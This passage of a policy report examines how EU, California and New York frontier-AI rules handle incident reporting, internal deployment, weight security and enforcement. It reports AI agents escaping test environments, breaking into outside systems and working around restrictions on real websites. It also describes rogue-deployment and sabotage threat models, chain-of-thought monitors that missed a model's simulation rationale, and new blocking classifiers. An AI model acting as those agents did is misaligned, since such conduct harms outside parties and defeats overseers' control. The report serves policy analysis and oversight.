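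The Commission was poorly placed to pursue any of the labs in July. The duty to report was nearly a year old, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including penalties, began only on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how few people it had to enforce the rules.

### Would an earlier report have helped?

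If a law had covered serious containment failures even before they harmed anyone outside the lab, the alert of 27 June could have started the reporting period. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the break-in.

An early report might not have prevented anything. The agency would have needed staff who could understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and OpenAI's own responders had just decided that stopping was unnecessary. But writing the report would have forced someone to ask what the agents were doing, and might have alerted the people in charge to the late-May observations.

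First reports can also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had revised its account after further experiments led it to conclude that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task. The EU's system of updates and final reports would capture a correction like this. In California, a developer may amend its report but does not have to.

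### What the labs changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after it began investigating on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down work with the family of research models mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

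OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These might have changed the decision of 27 June.

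Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards now have to commit to cutting off internet access by default, checking that each challenge can be solved, monitoring the model throughout, and wording limits as instructions. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, when it could have told Claude not to use the internet.

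In later tests, Anthropic's live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A lab that relied on such a monitor could fail to discover an incident, and the period for reporting it would then never start.

Anthropic also added pre-release tests for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a misconfigured hacking challenge that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic replicated that situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

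On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

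### Law, publicity or the labs' own reviews?

The evidence that the law influenced the labs is weak. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was publishing early findings to help defenders, and it later attributed its new safeguards to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. It took its most urgent steps before California's hearing and before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. The coming enforcement powers may have encouraged openness, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned them.

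Publicity mattered more than the rules. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI discovered its own role, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic said it started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It then alerted Irregular on 27 July, which may be how Meta's case came to light, though neither company has confirmed this. Meta publicly confirmed its case after Mann's report in The Information.

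The labs' own reviews determined much of what they fixed. Anthropic's search led directly to its new controls on evaluations, and the company announced the October suspension with the findings of its own investigation. Anthropic had already begun a company-wide effort to harden its systems in April, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort largely overlooked evaluations by outside companies, where the intrusions happened.

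Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of it from journalists months later.

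## Do the rules reach models that labs use only internally?

Labs usually give a new model to their own staff before releasing it. This internal deployment often involves a lab's most capable model, yet most duties in the frontier rules start when a developer releases a model. California's SB 53 addresses internal use directly. The EU's AI Act may also cover it, but lawyers disagree about how far.

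### Why internal use matters

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. More recent gaps seem to be shorter. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). METR estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in the updated text of Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

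An internal model can be more dangerous than the version customers get. Staff often use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model may also be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. It could sabotage safety research or the training of its successor, or copy its own weights to an outside computer. An employee with access could misuse the model or steal it.

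METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

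### Can the EU's AI Act bind a model nobody sells?

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system combines a model with the other parts it needs to do useful work, such as an interface and access to tools. The Act applies to systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. According to the European Commission, placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, a lab that supplies its model to nobody has not placed it on the market.

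The argument for covering internal models relies on the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. It has four steps:

1. A lab builds its model into its own system, such as a coding agent.
2. It puts that system into service for its own use.
3. The model then counts as placed on the market, even though the lab has not sold it.
4. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

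The exemption in the fourth step covers internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's 2024 guidance adds the condition that the model must not have systemic risk. This supports the argument, because a leading lab's newest model would normally fail that condition.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the strange result that the Act covers systems built on a lab's specialised models but not its general-purpose models, which are usually more capable.

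The law firm Weil takes a narrower view in *Are you a GPAI model provider*. It says the Act generally does not apply to models used only internally, with exceptions for those that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. That is sound advice for most companies, but few of them have systemic-risk models.

The Act's articles provide a better counter-argument. Their definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A lab could argue that its staff's use of an unreleased model is part of developing it. On that reading, the model is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, so the recital's sentence about systemic risk does not apply to it. The recital can't override the definition, because recitals can help courts interpret an article but can't override it.

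Another exemption covers models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this one is narrow, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately and a general-purpose model rarely has only one purpose. A lab that let only its staff in California use a model could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

The case for coverage is strongest when a model does ordinary work for the business, such as writing code for a product already sold in Europe, and weakest when engineers are only testing the model. Using a model to help build the next one falls in between, and this use worries safety researchers most.

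Pistillo still called the question open in May 2026. It became more pressing after the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

### What the Code asks about internal use

Developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout a model's life, as Freshfields explains. The EU's Code of Practice defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must also describe in the Model Report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

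A lab sends the AI Office its Model Report when it places the model on the market. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, the main document covering an internal model is the lab's general safety framework, so the Office may not learn how the lab used the model for research until the work is finished. If the lab never releases the model, and internal use doesn't count as placing it on the market, the Office may never receive a Model Report.

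The Code's rule on reassessment also suits internal models badly. A lab must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the lab decides which changes are material. Staff may retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, without the version number and launch date of a public release, so there may be no obvious moment for a new assessment.

### California's confidential summaries

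SB 53 covers frontier models whether or not a developer releases them, so it avoids the EU's scope problem. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. The developer must also review whether its protections are adequate before it decides to use a model "extensively internally".

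That review is the closest thing in American law to an internal release gate. But Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 does not define "extensively". A lab could let 50 researchers use a model for weeks and argue that this was still a limited trial.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Bloomberg Government, these are due every three months unless the developer specifies another frequency. The summaries are confidential and do not have to include the underlying test results. No independent body verifies them, although SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns.

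Even summaries sent every three months can come too late to warn the state about a particular model. If a lab started using a model internally the day after sending a summary and released it six weeks later, the public would have the model before the next summary was due. The summaries are better suited to showing the state how a lab's internal use changes over a year.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on internal use. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It calls for tests of whether models scheme or escape human control, but Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce it only once a developer released a system externally.

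| Rule | What it asks about internal use | When officials find out | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assess the ability to automate AI research; describe the lab's own use | When the model goes on the market, or after a serious incident | Unclear whether internal use alone triggers the duties | Delaney and colleagues, Kwon and Casper |
| California SB 53 | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No test results and no independent check | Kwon and Casper |
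| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As California | As California | As California | Delaney and colleagues |
| US voluntary framework | Limit staff access during the review, reportedly | When a lab submits a model | Voluntary and unpublished | Nolan |

### Could a US review stop a lab from using its own model?

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 may restrict internal use more directly than any of these laws. Nolan, citing Axios, reports that a lab's employees would have limited access to a model during the government's review, which can last up to 30 days.

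This could slow down a lab that builds with its own newest model. Kwon and Casper report that by early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If the limits applied to everyday engineering, staff would have to go back to an older model and move any automated projects onto it. Internal models typically have a two-month lead over public ones, so a 30-day review would take up about half the time the lab had its best model to itself.

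The actual effect may be much smaller. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready to launch, so staff could already have used earlier versions for weeks. The public also doesn't know whether the limits apply to those earlier versions, or to the safety staff who would have to fix any flaws the reviewers found. The aim may only be to prevent leaks during the review.

Strict limits could also backfire by giving labs another reason to keep their best models in-house. A lab has no reason to submit a model it never intends to release, and it could avoid submitting one this way if doing so meant losing the model for a month.

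### Protecting the weights

A lab has to guard a model's weights from the start of training, whether or not it plans to release the model. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum standard for that security.

The EU's Code is more demanding. Signatories must decide which kinds of attacker their security should stop. They must also protect against insider threats, which under the Code include a model copying itself out of the lab or committing sabotage. In their Model Reports, they must describe all the security measures they have in place.

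The two rules also treat theft of a model differently. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, so a spy could copy a model without the lab having to report it under that part of the law. The Code's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such a theft much better.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether labs have strengthened their security because of these rules. Anthropic introduced its level 3 security measures with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the EU's duties applied and before California passed SB 53. A published security level also describes what a company intends its defences to withstand, which may differ from what they would withstand in a real attack.

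Labs have good reason to keep the details private. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs report on insider threats only to regulators, because a public account could help a malicious employee. But they also say that, eight months after the Code's duties began, current practice in this area has safety gaps.

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers requests for information, including about how they prevent theft of their models, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless. The Office did not name the recipients. Their answers could give the Office the before-and-after comparison that the public lacks.

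### The reports labs have published

Anthropic has published several reports on these risks. In 2026 it issued one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report in February, then a redacted risk report in August. SB 53 took effect on 1 January and may have influenced these reports, but it requires confidential summaries rather than public reports of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents the August report as part of Anthropic's long-standing efforts to inform the public about AI risks.

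The labs' frameworks now also address internal use. Anthropic's February 2026 version has a threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control, but Google published that version in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

METR's assessment went further than either law requires. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored them. They could not veto the public report, but each could leave the project without the public knowing and could remove confidential information about itself. METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations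 with the companies affected its judgement.

Researchers have tried to turn such voluntary reports into a way of complying with the law. Delaney and colleagues propose a single report format for California, New York and the EU, and labs would write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures for public system cards and confidential reports to regulators. If labs adopted a common format, officials could compare their reports, which is difficult while each lab decides what its summary contains.

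### A proposed wait before AI builds better AI

None of these rules stops a lab from using a new model to build a stronger one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, argues that California will need to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and sharply speeds up progress.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a federal rule that would slow this process by making labs wait before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Patel (2026) writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer. Mowshowitz (2026) lists the rule as one of five principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Another would place outside evaluators inside labs with access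 like an employee's.

Suppose a lab trains a much stronger model every 120 days and uses each one to work on the next as soon as it is ready. With a 60-day wait, the lab could use its newest model for only half of that time, and with a 90-day wait, for a quarter. It would use older models the rest of the time, so research would continue more slowly. Internal models are also typically about 60 days ahead of public ones.

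The wait would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to define "much stronger", decide when a continually changing model was finished, and separate work on its successor from ordinary programming. The same coding agent might fix a billing system and a training program on the same day.

Patel supports the wait but would require the lab to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor, so that outsiders have time to find problems. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Patel's rule would have required Anthropic to release it anyway or give up using it to build the next model, unless the rule accepted the release of a version with stronger safeguards.

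Others think the proposal is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

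The proposal has no legal force, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's ideas had been poorly received outside Anthropic. The company has voluntarily adopted some of the five principles, but a lab that waited alone would risk falling behind its competitors.

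## What happens to a lab that does not comply?

The penalties for breaking frontier AI laws vary widely. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual revenue and order a model off the EU market. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California had announced a penalty against any lab under these laws. California's suit against OpenAI, the biggest case so far, relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

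### The EU's powers

The AI Office has been able to use the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information, such as a lab's Model Report.
2. If those are insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The lab must provide access, which can include source code.
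3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the lab to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A recall would do little against a model whose weights are already public.

The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the lab before it demands access or corrective measures. If the lab offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Companies often settle EU competition cases this way. Binding commitments could affect engineering more directly than a fine, because they could require the lab to add a specific test or security control.

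The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The percentage is lower than under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%), which governs online platforms. But the Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas 27 national systems enforce the GDPR, and critics consider some of them underfunded and inconsistent.

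The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. A lab might therefore change a test after a private conversation without outsiders ever hearing about it.

### The states' powers

SB 53 gives California much less power over a model. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law does not let officials order a model off the market.

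New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed that June had allowed $10 million and $30 million.

Most of Illinois's law also starts in 2027, so the state has had nothing to enforce yet. The law requires audits from 2028, which could make enforcement easier than in California, because auditors may find breaches that California officials would have to find themselves.

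| Rule | Who acts | Main powers | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | Demand information, test the model, require changes, restrict or recall it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Christoph |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million per violation | Forlini |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney General | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Governor's office |
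| US voluntary framework | Nobody | None, though the government has used export controls separately | None | Federal Register |

### What a fine would mean for a large lab

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would come to $68 billion:

3% × $68 billion = $2.04 billion

$2.04 billion ÷ $1 million = 2,040

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a lab with $68 billion in annual revenue collects in less than eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for that lab would be about 2,000 times as large.

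For now, the gap between EU and California fines is smaller, because the EU bases its fines on the preceding year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million. California could also allege several violations at once. If a lab skipped a promised test for ten models, a court might count ten violations and impose up to $10 million.

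Even that may not deter a lab in a hurry. Suppose finishing a promised test would delay a launch by a week and cost our lab, which has $68 billion in annual revenue, 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A lab that weighed only the fine against the lost revenue would skip the test even if it were certain to pay California's maximum for one violation. Under the EU's rules, the same lab would run the test if it saw more than about a 0.6% chance of the full $2 billion fine. Real fines are often below the maximum, and labs also worry about their reputation, but the EU's rules still give a much stronger incentive to run the test.

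### Enforcement in Brussels so far

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered security and copyright practices (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their safety duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

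The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the summer's break-ins. The Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

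By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could give officials much better evidence of changes in engineering practice than the public gets from system cards.

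In an open letter, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence that the Commission won't impose one. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months but fined nobody in the first year. Platforms that had treated that law as a formality still began to take it more seriously.

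Staffing is a bigger reason for doubt. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan, or about one for each company that received a request in August. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outside experts can help judge a test, but officials still have to prepare the enforcement case.

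With so few people, the Office will have to choose which companies to scrutinize. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and ask more of those that didn't. Meta, the most prominent company that refused to sign, can therefore expect more questions.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't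 appear to have added them.

OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

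The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was not ambiguous.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because it published its interpretation with the model instead of amending its framework first. SB 53 allows amendments if the developer publishes and justifies them. But a dispute over one unclear sentence would be a difficult first case for the state, because a court might accept that OpenAI had read its own policy in good faith.

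The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no finding or penalty over the model, so the allegation remains unresolved.

In September the Midas Project made another complaint. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. The framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in the year. The maximum fine under SB 53 for three violations would be $3 million.

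OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and that the newer document showed how its practices met specific regulations. But the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so it can't fully replace the missing tiers.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, the question would be whether its framework or the law required publication. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The missing assessment of loss of control is therefore harder to defend than the missing tier for manipulation, because manipulation is outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

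### Why California sued under older laws

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies.

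The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 mainly governs what a lab writes down and discloses, and state officials had already concluded that the break-in did not require a report. The older laws let the state challenge the testing itself and offer a stronger remedy. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order forcing OpenAI to stop such risky activities. An order that set conditions for OpenAI's test environments would be a much clearer case of law changing engineering practice than anything SB 53 has produced.

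According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which the incident-reporting rules had not revealed. The state says OpenAI otherwise supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

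California Attorney General Bonta had some influence over OpenAI before SB 53 took effect, because the company needed to settle the terms of its corporate restructuring with the state. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

Others are using general laws too. In August, state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer-protection and other laws. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, arguing that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations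 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Federal prosecutors could also get involved. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that a new group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would probably have broken federal computer-crime law. Proving criminal intent would be harder against a company whose agents acted without instructions.

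A lab's legal risk is therefore much larger than SB 53's fines. But general laws give little specific guidance to engineers, who may not learn what counts as an adequate safeguard until a judge decides the case.

### Could the law make labs promise less?

Under SB 53, a lab writes the rules that the state can punish it for breaking. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This could discourage labs from making precise promises.

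Violations of specific commitments are easier to prove than violations of vague ones. Suppose one lab promises to test for biological risks after every fourfold increase in effective compute, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both skip a test. The first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can argue that no test was appropriate. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first lab to copy the second's wording. Similarly, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI's framework tied particular safeguards to a particular rating.

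Several labs have weakened their promises to pause development, according to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, but this does not show that SB 53 was the reason.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the law's approach in *Trust but Verify*, its report on implementing SB 53. The report argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad methods, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own protections but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

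SB 53 also makes it harder for a lab to weaken its framework quietly, because customers, journalists and regulators elsewhere can see what the lab removed. The law's low fines are a weakness in other respects, but they give a lab little financial reason to abandon a precise policy that its engineers find useful.

If California raised its maximum fine to EU levels but still let labs write their own rules, it would strengthen the incentive to write vague ones. Higher fines would work better alongside minimum requirements that a lab couldn't remove. The EU's system is closer to this, because the Commission enforces duties in the AI Act itself and the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations. A vague framework therefore protects a lab less there.

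California's "trust but verify" approach does not require anyone outside a company to check whether it followed its framework, so officials depend heavily on investigations, watchdogs and employees.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only person able to tell officials that a lab cut a test short or ignored a warning. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

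The narrow definition matters because people outside the safety team can notice problems. An engineer who maintains a lab's payment system might see that an AI agent has obtained credentials it shouldn't have. That engineer may have to rely on general employment law for protection, and might stay silent if the legal position is unclear.

In August the AI Office opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. It also launched a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model to report the model's developer. A specific tip could be especially valuable to a team of 36, because they would know which document to request. The Office treats reports as confidential, but in a small safety team a manager may still be able to guess who knew about a problem.

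### Can the federal government block the state laws?

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for challenging state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state most affected, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

The order does not cancel any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law to a Justice Department task force, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* says that state laws otherwise remain enforceable unless Congress overrides them.

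In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law that requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It is not a frontier safety law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state law the order named. The intervention seems to have been the government's first attempt under the order to have a court strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to suspend enforcement, according to FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*.

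Some of xAI's arguments against Colorado's AI Act could still threaten SB 53. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claims that the Colorado law compels speech, burdens interstate commerce and is too vague. SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so a lab could argue that it compels speech too. xAI has also challenged a separate California law on disclosing training data. It failed to get a preliminary injunction and appealed.

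So far, the order has not stopped states from regulating frontier labs. New York finalised the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws that apply to all kinds of businesses, which makes it harder to challenge as state AI regulation.

Congress could change the position more decisively by passing a law that replaces the states' penalties with stronger ones or removes them without a substitute. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had not passed by mid-November, according to Barmann. In the meantime, a lab that ignored SB 53 because of the executive order would still be breaking California law.

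## How can one tell whether a rule caused a change?

A lab can change its tests after a law takes effect for other reasons. The effect of a rule is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done without the rule, but nobody can observe the latter.

Several possible causes also overlapped. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU's duties began, California's SB 53 took effect and Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Over the same year, labs released much stronger models and had to explain several public break-ins. If a lab added a filter against hacking requests in July 2026, it may have been responding to a law. But its newest model may also have been better at hacking, a bank may have asked for the filter before signing a contract, or engineers may have planned it a year earlier.

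Outsiders can also see labs' documents much more easily than their work. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a lab softened or withheld bad results. Researchers must therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can score labs against their promises, look at what happened when a rule ended, compare labs under different rules, or read the reasons labs give.

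### Scoring labs against their promises

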